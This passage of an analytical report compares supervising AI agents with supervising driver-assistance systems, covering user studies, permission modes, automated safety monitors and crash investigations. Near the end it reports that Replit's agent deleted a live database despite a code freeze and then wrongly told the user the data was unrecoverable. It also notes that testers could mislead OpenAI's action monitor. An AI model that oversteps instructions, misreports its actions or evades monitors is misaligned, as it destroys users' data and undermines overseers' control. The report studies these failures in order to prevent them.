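Errors in finished work are harder to spot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. In a billing program, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%.

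Participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but often they only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. Only 35 cases produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those the participant failed to recognise what it meant. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

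Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this last result holds in larger studies, practice with agents alone will not make people better at supervising them.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price it could not find. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. In a follow-up study, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's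 process had looked reasonable.

### A click is like a glance

A click on "approve" shows only that someone was there, as does a 0.2-second glance under Ford's timer. Tracking users' eyes might not solve the problem. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues wore eye-tracking glasses, and their gaze did not reliably distinguish the tasks where they fixed a defect from those where they missed it. Time was a better guide. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also spent a larger share of the tasks they got right not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A monitoring system that treated typing as a sign of attention would therefore have rated people as less attentive when they fixed the defect. A long pause doesn't prove attention either, because the user may have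 left the desk.

### When fewer approvals can mean better supervision

Anthropic argues that experienced Claude Code users automatically approve more actions because they supervise differently, though the increase could also be a sign of overreliance. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user who occasionally corrects an agent may well be supervising it better than one who approves every step.

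The data fit this account but do not establish it. Experienced users may give agents harder tasks, which need more correction. The interruption rate leaves out harmful actions that nobody interrupted. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often.

Interrupting an agent works as a safeguard only if the user can still prevent or repair the damage. This seems possible for most actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Approval prompts are most useful for irreversible actions, provided the agent asks before acting. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that if the agent asks after it has taken an irreversible action, the user gets notification rather than control.

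### How the job differs from driving

A driver supervises one car, while a user may run several agents at once. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the agent running and come back later to review its work. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that nobody can review every decision made by hundreds of agents, so supervisors have to choose which agents to check.

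Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. This may be because agents can act faster than a person can read, and long tasks involve too many steps to approve one at a time.

An agent can pause to ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. Pausing does not necessarily slow the work. In an experiment with 48 participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants strongly preferred checking this way.

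Errors that surface late make supervision harder, because the user may approve many more actions before learning of them. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task the agent had visibly failed. When one successful task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the results suggest that people become careful after a failure they can see and soon relax again, so an error that stays hidden would not prompt the same care.

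### Improving human review

One way to help users is to ask them better questions. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 48 people using agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision was organised around a plan, but plans did less to help users correct such actions once they appeared. An agent can also make mistakes in carrying out a good plan. For example, the office manager may approve "email the suppliers" without seeing that the agent has picked the wrong address.

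Better displays have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with only 12 participants. Those who spotted a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds, down from 271, but overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. Participants who missed an error were more confident in their answer, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The interface's green check marks may have led users to trust answers they should have doubted.

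In Yan's experiment, letting users set rules in advance did not help. A group of 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for the group asked to approve each action individually. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group separately, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Participants in both groups reported feeling in control.

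Mitchell and colleagues recommend changing how the work is organized as well as the interface. Users could record their own decision before seeing the agent's, review related actions as a batch, and take breaks or rotate between tasks. These ideas draw on research into other kinds of automation and deserve testing with agents. The main objection is that all of these measures except batching take time, and people use agents to save time.

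### Automated monitors and what is left for people

Anthropic and OpenAI have replaced most human approvals with automated ones. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. A classifier model allows or blocks any action that the standing rules have not already allowed. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Codex can use a similar system, which, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, changes the reviewer without giving the agent more permissions.

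The strongest evidence for this approach is the experiment with planted commands, because Anthropic ran its classifier on the same 1,053 prompts:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. Using the testers as a second check would have stopped only six more, raising the share to 89.6%.

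Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and Anthropic used a model to grade the harm.

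Automated monitors also make mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic says the classifier is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers could mislead OpenAI's reviewer in some cases, and say users should not rely on it to catch a model deliberately hiding its intentions. Because a monitor works the same way across every user's sessions, one blind spot can affect all of them, whereas careless people tend to miss different things.

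Sending difficult cases to a person does not ensure that the person will examine them. In a third group in Yan's study, a model screened the 18 actions and passed ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time.

It is also unclear how many actions a system should refer to a human reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate. In its simulation, safety improves at first as the system refers more actions, then declines as the reviewer tires. The paper names a study with real reviewers as the next step. Referring very few actions is also risky, because people are bad at spotting rare hazards, as the driving research found. Developers could measure that risk by planting harmless fake hazards among the few requests that still reach a reviewer.

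## Confusion about which mode the system is in

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode a system is in or what it will do in that mode. A person with such a belief can pay close attention to an automated system and still supervise it badly. A driver who thinks the car is steering will not steer, and a user who thinks an agent will ask before deleting files will not check what it is about to delete.

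The idea comes from aviation. Sarter and Woods (1993) studied for NASA how pilots worked with airliners' flight management systems, computers that can fly a programmed route in many different modes. One chapter of their report is titled "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?"

A person makes a mode error by doing something that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Typing a password with caps lock on is a mild example. According to the chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* in *Behind Human Error*, a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a device that treats the same input differently in different modes. Designers can therefore prevent mode errors without making people more careful.

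People may not know which mode is active, may miss a change between modes, or may know the mode but misjudge what it does. Someone who misjudges what a mode does often also misjudges what they need to do themselves. Rijkswaterstaat's *Who is driving?* defines mode confusion as uncertainty about whether the driver or the vehicle controls each part of the driving.

### Steering that stops while cruise control continues

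Before the 2023 recall, a driver who pulled on the wheel could accidentally turn off Autosteer, the steering half of Tesla's Autopilot, and leave cruise control running. The car held its speed, and on a straight road the driver might feel little difference until the next bend. NHTSA traced 111 crashes to drivers accidentally turning off Autosteer this way, and in all of them the car left the road.

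These crashes are the strongest link between modes and harm in the investigations. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) lists drivers' failure to recognise that Autosteer is cancelled or not engaged as a collision risk. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but recalled the cars, partly to reduce mode confusion. However, the crash category describes what happened to the controls, not what the drivers believed. Some drivers may have noticed the change immediately but failed to correct the steering in time.

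A driver can also override part of a system without switching it off. The driver in the Katy crash did this, and so did a driver in Key Largo, Florida, who overrode his cruise control. The Katy driver told police that the software was on. He may have misunderstood what the car was doing, or he may have been looking for an excuse.

### BlueCruise's two modes

Ford's BlueCruise has two modes with different requirements for the driver. In hands-required mode, the car checks the driver's gaze and the force on the steering wheel, and it can cruise at up to 113 mph. In hands-free mode, it checks only the driver's gaze, and the limit is 80 mph. Each mode has its own icon on the instrument panel. If a driver in hands-free mode accelerates past 80 mph, for example to overtake, BlueCruise automatically switches to hands-required mode, and the driver must then hold the wheel without having chosen to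 change modes.

NTSB did not link this switch to either Ford crash, and both cars were travelling below 80 mph. Data from the San Antonio trip suggest that the driver could follow the mode changes. In a ten-minute stretch ending five and a half minutes before the crash, the car moved several times between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise. Twice it displayed a message to put hands on the wheel as it left hands-free mode, and both times it detected the driver's hands within two seconds.

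The Philadelphia trip shows how quickly modes can change. Between 113 and 86 seconds before impact, BlueCruise went from standby to off, back to standby, then to hands-required and finally hands-free mode. The driver may have made all of these changes on purpose, since the data do not distinguish her actions from the car's.

BlueCruise can also be on in eight different configurations, each with different protection. In either of its two modes, the driver may have automatic emergency braking on or off, and may use ordinary cruise control or a version that adjusts to speed limits. NTSB recommended that Ford require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is running.

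### The 65 mph limit

Ford's cruise control also has what amounts to an unmarked mode, because above 65 mph it does not slow for stationary vehicles, meaning those the car's sensors have never registered as moving. The restriction does not apply to a car that the sensors tracked in motion before it braked to a stop. A driver who has felt the Ford slow behind braking traffic many times at 70 mph may reasonably expect it to slow for a stopped car too.

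The two BlueCruise icons distinguish hands-free mode from hands-required mode, but they don't distinguish speeds above 65 mph from speeds below it. The owner's manual is also of little help, since it gives a general warning that cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system".

Both Fords were going faster than 65 mph when they crashed, but the NTSB did not find that either driver had misjudged the cruise control. The limit helps explain why the cars did not slow down, but the idea that it confuses drivers is an inference from the design.

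### What drivers do in road tests

Studies on public roads provide more direct evidence of what drivers believe. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, had 16 people drive a modified Volvo near Gothenburg for about 45 minutes each. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and a simulated Level 3 mode, in which a person hidden in the back seat drove. All participants already drove cars with adaptive cruise control, and the researchers explained the modes to them beforehand.

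The drivers still made each kind of error:

- **Missing a change:** three drivers switched Level 2 off unintentionally, six times in all, by pressing the brake or accelerator. They noticed after a while but did not understand why it had happened.
- **Not knowing the mode:** three drivers were unsure which mode they were in after Level 3 asked them to take over. Two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2, but it returned to manual driving.
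- **Misjudging the mode:** five drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, although it required hands on. Some may have been testing the system, and others may have thought they were in Level 3.

The sample was small and the drivers had little time to learn. All three cases of confusion after a takeover request happened at the first request, so experience probably helps with that problem. But some drivers repeated other errors, such as switching Level 2 off by accident, because they got no feedback on what they had done wrong.

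An earlier study by Wilson and colleagues, *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study* (2020), observed 21 drivers using a Level 2 car on a public highway. Some accidentally switched the automation off and kept believing it was driving. Kim and colleagues report that these drivers often discovered the change because the car failed to slow down, and that they could miss it even when the car made a sound. In a Tesla that had lost Autosteer but kept cruise control, they would not have had this clue, because the car would still have controlled its speed.

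Drivers can be wrong about which mode the car is in even when the display is clear. Banks and colleagues filmed people driving a Tesla Model S for *Is partially automated driving a bad idea* (2018). Some did not realise that Autopilot was engaged, although the display showed that it was.

### Permission modes in an AI agent

Programming agents have modes too. They determine which actions the agent may take without asking, and so what the user has to check. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, as of November 2026, describes six:

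| Mode | Who decides whether an action goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user, for most file edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | The user, except for file edits and common file commands in the working folder |
| Plan | The user approves a plan before the agent edits anything, with an exception described below |
| Auto | A classifier model |
| Don't ask | Rules set in advance; the agent may do nothing else |
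| Bypass permissions | Nobody, apart from a short list of dangerous actions |

The names of these modes do not fully describe them. "Accept edits" also lets the agent delete, move and copy files in the working folder. "Plan" normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan, but not in a terminal session where the user has made bypass mode available. In such a session the agent is still instructed to plan first, but Claude Code does not enforce this, so a user who switched to plan mode because it seemed safe would be relying on the model to follow that instruction.

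In plan mode, pressing Shift and Tab together normally moves the session to the next mode. But if the agent has just presented a plan for approval, the same keys approve it. A user who wants to leave plan mode and doesn't notice that the plan has arrived could therefore approve it by accident and start the agent working. This fits the aviation definition of a mode error, because the user's action is right for one state of the system and wrong for the other.

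Some approvals also change the mode. The first option for approving a plan normally switches the session to auto mode. When the agent asks to run a single command, the user may see an option to approve it and switch to auto mode for everything that follows. The wording is explicit, but people who have clicked through fifty prompts may not read to the end of it.

### Settings that outlast the user's memory of them

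A user may also start work in a mode they did not choose that day. Claude Code starts in the mode set by the launch command. If the command doesn't set one, it uses the mode in its settings files, and if they don't set one either, it uses a built-in default. A project's settings override the user's own, so the same person can get different modes in different folders.

Claude Code's rules for settings may put a user in a mode she did not choose. Suppose a programmer has chosen manual mode for all her work and opens a colleague's project whose settings file specifies auto mode. For safety, Claude Code ignores that line in a project file. But according to Anthropic's documentation, it then uses the built-in default instead of her personal setting, and in most terminal sessions that default is now auto mode. She would apparently end up in auto mode even though the safeguard was supposed to prevent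 the project from choosing it.

Individual permissions can persist too. According to Claude Code Playbook's *Permission Modes*, a third-party guide, approval to edit files lasts until the session ends, while approval of a shell command can last beyond it for that project folder. A user who returns a month later may have forgotten the approval and assume that nothing risky is happening because no prompt appears.

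Updates can change which mode a system starts in. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, developers had to enable it with a special command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode. In a terminal, Claude Code displays a notice of the change once, at the top of the first session it affects. Some runs that developers start from a script used to start in auto mode, but since version 2.1.302 they start in manual mode unless the developer chooses otherwise.

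Changing the model can change the mode. Auto mode does not support some older models, so a session that uses one starts in manual mode. The model that reviews the agent's actions can also vary with the provider and the organisation's rules. A user has to start a session with a debug log and search it to find out which model reviewed the actions.

When one agent delegates work to another, it is harder for the user to know what has permission to run. In auto mode, the classifier reviews messages between agents before Claude Code delivers them. The review may catch a dangerous request, but it does not show the user which permissions the second agent has. Developers who build products on Claude Code face a related problem. They can write a function that passes requests to a person, but Anthropic warns that in auto, plan or bypass mode, Claude Code can approve some actions before that function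 runs.

### Instructions that drop out of a long session

Some restrictions on an agent exist only in the conversation, such as a user's instruction at the start to leave the live database alone. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, so software may shorten or remove older messages. If the instruction is lost, the agent's behaviour may change while the mode shown on the screen stays the same.

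Users can also remove their own instructions without realising it. Claude Code has an optional setting that lets the user approve a plan and clear the planning conversation in one step. If the user mentioned a restriction during planning but the written plan doesn't include it, that step could erase it. A rule in the settings file that denies the action is safer, because Claude Code applies it in every mode, regardless of what remains in the conversation.

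### How strong the evidence about agents is

Product documentation shows where users could go wrong, but it doesn't show how often they do. The best evidence of actual confusion is still the study by Shome and colleagues on taking over from an agent. Reports of damage are harder to interpret because some users whose agents damaged files while running without approval may have forgotten the setting, while others may have knowingly accepted the risk. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask users which mode they thought the agent was in before showing them the actual mode.

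Which way the user is wrong about the mode also matters more for agents than for cars. When a car stops steering and the driver doesn't notice, nobody is steering, but an agent that drops from auto to manual mode unnoticed just waits at a prompt and wastes some time. The serious mistake with an agent is believing it will ask before acting when it won't.

### Making modes harder to confuse

Having fewer modes would reduce this confusion. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Feldhütter and colleagues in which drivers made more mode errors when they alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 than when they had only Level 2. But developers of agents should be careful about removing the middle options. If users had to choose between approving every action and letting the agent act without approval, many who were tired of prompts would let it act without approval. It may be better to keep a few modes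 whose names accurately describe what they allow, so that a mode called "accept edits" does not also allow deletions.

The current mode should be visible when it matters. Claude Code shows it in words in the status bar, which is a good start, but the driving studies suggest that people overlook displays. An approval prompt could also state what the agent will do without asking once the user approves. When a mode ends unexpectedly, the system should give the reason, because the Volvo drivers who were not given one repeated their mistakes.

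Agents should never become more permissive without the user's clear consent. Claude Code doesn't ask for confirmation when the user switches to auto mode with the keyboard shortcut. Confirming would take a second or two. An agent that falls back to manual mode only needs to notify the user, whereas a car that stops steering has to make sure the driver has taken over.

Finally, developers should log every change of mode. Ford's cars did not record whether the speed-limit version of cruise control was on. NTSB inferred that it was off in the Philadelphia crash only because the car was going too fast for it to have been on, and could not determine its status in the San Antonio crash. NTSB has asked for rules requiring new Level 2 cars to record when the system was available, when it was engaged and when it did not start on request. An agent's log could include the old mode, the new one, and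 whether the user, a settings file or an update made the change. Developers could then count how often users reverse a change within seconds, as a first estimate of how often modes surprise people.

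## Use outside the conditions a system was designed for

A driver can know which mode a car is in and still use that mode on a road its designers never intended it for. Manufacturers can keep a system inside its operational design domain by telling drivers where it works, programming it to detect unsuitable conditions and warn the driver, or programming it not to run in them. US investigators have examined an example of each approach.

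### Telling drivers: Williston and Delray Beach

Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use Autopilot's steering on limited-access highways. Traffic enters and leaves these roads only by ramps, so nothing should cross in front of the car. The software did not enforce the instruction, and drivers could turn Autopilot on wherever the car could follow the lane markings.

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling on Autopilot at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, on a divided highway that side roads cross at ground level. An oncoming truck turned left across the car's path. The car went under the semitrailer, and the driver died. Neither Autopilot nor automatic emergency braking slowed the car, because Tesla had not designed them to recognise a truck crossing from the side.

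In its 2017 report, NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it traced to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. NTSB then issued recommendation H-17-41, which asked six manufacturers, including Tesla, to add safeguards that limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

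The same kind of crash happened again on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida. A Model 3 was traveling at about 69 mph on another highway with crossing traffic, where the limit was 55, when a truck pulled out across the road. The car hit it about ten seconds after the driver had switched Autopilot on. As in the earlier crash, the car went under the trailer and its driver died. NTSB gave much the same cause as before, but this time it listed Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot could run as a contributing factor. It also faulted NHTSA for having no method of checking whether manufacturers had built in such limits.

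Tesla had told NTSB that an operational design domain does not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where to use it. SAE's standard partly supports this argument, since it leaves that judgement to the driver at Level 2. But the standard also calls for the manufacturer to define the domain, and Tesla had done so in its manual. The driver's responsibility for choosing the road does not justify leaving out a safeguard against bad choices, especially when the car already has satellite positioning and a map.

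In two crashes, the manual's instruction failed to prevent the situation it was meant to prevent, the second time after NTSB had pointed out the problem. Two crashes are too few to show how many drivers ignored the manual. Drivers also had to judge the weather for themselves, and NHTSA's later review of Autopilot included 145 crashes in which the car lost grip.

### Warning drivers: cameras in glare, fog and dust

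The car has to detect fog and low sun itself, because they do not appear on a map. Tesla's Full Self-Driving relies entirely on cameras to sense the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and alert the driver.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD software in October 2024, after four reported crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. From Tesla's answers, NHTSA learned of more such crashes, in which the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA therefore upgraded the case to an engineering analysis,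 EA26-002, which covers about 3.2 million cars. It is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

The task is difficult because the software has to judge how well the cameras can see mostly from their own images. If glare hides the car ahead, the picture may look much like one of an empty road. Radar would provide a separate check, since glare does not affect it. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. The document is not public, and its title proves little by itself.

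A warning also has to come early enough for the driver to respond. The letter asks Tesla how long the software takes to recognise an obstruction once it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time remains before the system hands over control. Drivers in Horrey and Wickens's simulator study took 1.5 to 2 seconds on average to respond, so an alert in the last second would have been too late for them.

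Making the software more sensitive would produce earlier warnings but also more false ones, and drivers learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. NHTSA has asked Tesla how often its software gives false alarms and how often it misses real hazards, and whether changes to reduce false alarms and needless braking made it miss more. It also asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Tesla may have had many false alarms, but a driver looking at a phone would hear a chime and not see a yellow message.

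Tesla began work on a software update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of processing camera data, called direct photon counting, eliminates the effect of glare.

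NHTSA cannot yet say how often these failures happen. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may have been more than nine. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for the miles driven each month in each driving mode, which would let it calculate a rate for the crashes it knows about. Tesla was due to answer all 24 questions by 12 August, but *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about crash records and design changes. NHTSA's 18-month target for completing an engineering analysis falls in September 2027.

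### When the failure lies inside the domain

A second investigation of Full Self-Driving, PE25-012, concerns conditions the system is supposed to handle. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened the case in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars. According to Reuters' *U.S. probes driver assistance software in 2.9 million Tesla vehicles* (2025), the agency had more than 50 reports of traffic violations, as well as a series of crashes. Cars had driven through red lights and against the direction of traffic.

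Tesla offers the system on city streets, where traffic lights are ordinary, so restricting it to suitable conditions would not have prevented these violations unless Tesla had excluded junctions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) therefore asks whether the system detects signals, signs and lane markings accurately and responds to them properly. The remedy for such a failure of competence is better software or better supervision. The case was still at its first stage in March 2026, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time to provide some answers.

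The two kinds of failure can overlap. A car that misses a red light because the sun is behind the light has failed at an ordinary task, in a condition that may be outside those it was designed for. Investigators need to know which kind of failure occurred, because a manufacturer that only improves its fog warnings won't stop its cars from missing red lights.

### Blocking use: BlueCruise's mapped roads

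Ford restricts BlueCruise's hands-free mode to the mapped highways it calls Blue Zones. NTSB praised this restriction because it does not depend on drivers following instructions. Ford made no Level 2 cars in 2017, so it had not received recommendation H-17-41, but it had done what NTSB recommended.

Both Ford crashes in 2024 happened on Blue Zone roads, so the restriction to those roads worked as designed but did not prevent them. Ford had set the boundary by road features such as ramps, lane width and curves, rather than by what the car's sensors could handle. At highway speed, the braking system was unlikely to respond to a stopped car in the dark, which can appear on any Blue Zone road.

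Another gap is that BlueCruise applies the same rules in work zones as elsewhere. A closed or narrowed lane usually ends hands-free mode, but the lanes in the Philadelphia work zone were still wide enough for it to continue. BlueCruise also doesn't respond to a reduced speed limit unless the driver has turned on Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, an optional Ford cruise control that follows speed limits. The car could therefore drive itself at 72 mph through a 45 mph zone.

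Turning that option on would have helped only a little if the driver had chosen the highest setting, which lets the car exceed the limit by 20 mph. The car could then have gone through the work zone at 65 mph, with about twice the kinetic energy it would have had at the 45 mph limit. Some tolerance is reasonable, because a car that keeps strictly to the limit can obstruct faster traffic. But NTSB argues that a driver choosing a 20 mph tolerance would also have to understand how badly the car detects stationary objects at night, which is not a realistic expectation.

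A driver could also use BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking turned off, which removed a protection when inattention was most likely. Neither driver had done so, and the setting returns to "on" each time the car starts. In hands-required mode, the top cruising speed is 113 mph, far above what the braking system can be expected to handle. For comparison, Euro NCAP tests whether cruise control responds to a stationary car at speeds up to about 81 mph.

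NTSB asked Ford to choose speed tolerances that account for traffic, road complexity and the system's abilities. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds. The department's existing policy on automated vehicles covers only Levels 3 to 5.

### Where a boundary for an AI agent could lie

The same methods are available for AI agents. A user can tell an agent to leave something alone, a developer can run a classifier that looks for signs of trouble, and either can withhold the permission the agent would need. Instructions work differently here because they go to the machine as well as the person. An agent will usually follow an instruction, so people can easily mistake it for a safeguard.

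Because an agent has no fixed task, its domain is harder to define than a car's. A list of permitted tasks would either exclude most of its useful work or be too vague to enforce. "Office administration", for example, covers both reading an invoice and paying it. It is more practical to limit what the agent can reach and change. For the agent that reconciles supplier invoices, the limits could look like this:

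| Limit on | Example | What enforces it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent can draft emails but has no function for sending them | The program that runs the agent, which offers the model only certain tools | A general tool, such as a terminal, can replace many missing ones |
| Data | The agent can read bank records but not change them | The database, which checks the agent's credentials | The agent copies private records into an email |
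| Spending | The agent can spend at most $500 a month | The bank or card issuer | The agent pays the wrong supplier $400 |
| Reversibility | The system keeps deleted files for 30 days | The file store | Nobody notices the deletion for two months |
| Environment | The agent works on a copy of the accounts | A separate machine with no access to the live accounts | Someone copies a wrong result into the live accounts |

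In each row, something other than the model enforces the limit. A database that blocks an agent from deleting records will do so whether the agent has misunderstood its task, lost an earlier instruction or followed a malicious one hidden in a web page. These limits resemble Ford's map restriction, which works without judging the driver's attention or the scene ahead.

Limits on AI agents share the weaknesses of limits on driver-assistance systems. A limit can be much too generous, as Ford's 20 mph tolerance was. A firm that sets its agent's spending limit at $50,000 to avoid interruptions has effectively set no limit. Permissions that are reasonable separately can also be dangerous in combination. It may be acceptable for an agent to read confidential files or to send email, but an agent with both permissions can send the files to anyone.

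NTSB's recommendation on emergency braking suggests a useful rule for AI agents: the more freely an agent may act, the fewer protections its user should be able to switch off. For example, a developer could allow an agent to delete files without asking only while backups are running, and keep those backups where the agent's credentials cannot reach them.

These limits can cap the damage from mistakes in the agent's permitted work, but they don't ensure that it does that work correctly. If the agent has permission to email suppliers and quotes the wrong amount, the failure resembles a car running a red light on a street where it was supposed to work.

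### The Replit deletion

An incident in July 2025 shows the difference between an instruction and a permission. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose users create software by describing what they want. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and told the agent to make no changes without his approval. The agent still ran a command that deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

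The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. The agent also produced an explanation of its mistake, in which it said it had panicked. Such explanations are poor evidence of a cause, because a model can generate a plausible account of an action without any record of what led to it.

The public record does not show whether the freeze instruction had dropped out of the text the model was processing or the model still had it and acted against it. In either case, the deletion would have failed if Replit had removed the agent's permission to write to the live database when the freeze began. Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze, so he could only ask for one.

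Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company would automatically separate development databases from those used by live applications, and that it was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. The first measure limits the agent's environment, and the second limits its tools.

Most of what is known about the case comes from Lemkin's posts and Masad's replies, and no outside investigator published the logs. But Masad accepted that the agent had deleted live data, so the central facts are not in dispute. One case can't establish how often agents ignore a freeze, but it is enough to show that a firm needs more than an instruction in a conversation to protect data it must not lose.

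Controlling an agent through permissions has drawbacks too. Lemkin's agent needed write access to a database for most of the project, because it could not have built the application otherwise. Somebody would have had to remove that access when the freeze began and remember to restore it afterward. Separate databases avoid much of this trouble, because the agent can work freely on one and has no access to the other.

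### A proposal to authorise every action

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) develops the idea of outside enforcement into a design for large organisations. Its central rule is that an agent may propose an action but may not carry it out without authorisation. One part of the system receives the proposal, a second determines whether policy allows it, and a third issues an authorisation for that action. An enforcement point then checks the authorisation before the target system acts. The organisation writes its policies as code, for example to govern when an agent may change a price.

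The design guarantees that every action passing through the enforcement point carries a valid authorisation. Goujon states that this guarantee holds only if every path by which an agent could act has an enforcement point, the cryptographic keys are secure, and the action carried out is the same as the one authorised. A forgotten database password in a settings file would break the first condition, because the agent could use it to bypass the enforcement point.

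Goujon also requires every autonomous action to be reversible, so an agent could not email a customer unless a person approved it. The added work might be modest, since irreversible actions were rare in Anthropic's sample, but the approvals would be subject to all the weaknesses of human review. The proposal is conceptual. It sets targets, such as fixing faults in under a minute, but reports no test of whether a working system meets them. It also cannot guarantee that the policies are good, and a mistake they authorised would pass every check.

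### Text has no measurable edge

The main objection to an operating domain for agents is that the text they read has no measurable equivalent of driving conditions. A car can measure lane width and speed, and an instrument can record visibility even in fog. But a supplier and a fraudster can send a firm identical emails asking it to pay the supplier through a new bank account. Because the wording doesn't show when a request is beyond the agent's competence, a developer cannot program the agent to stop at that point.

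This is a serious problem for any method that depends on detecting unsuitable input, but it matters less for methods that block actions. Ford's map restriction needs only the car's position, and a bank that doesn't know which email was genuine can still refuse payments to any new account until the manager has phoned the supplier. Developers can therefore set firm limits on what an agent does even if they cannot say exactly which situations it can handle.

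Developers could still use testing to estimate where an agent works reliably. They might measure how often it makes mistakes in each kind of work, such as matching invoices or drafting contracts, and let it run unattended only where errors are rare. Something would then have to assign each new job to a category. If another AI model does this, it may misjudge the same unusual jobs that the agent gets wrong. Tesla's software has a similar problem because it has to use its cameras to detect when those cameras are impaired.

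## Product names, marketing claims and what users believe

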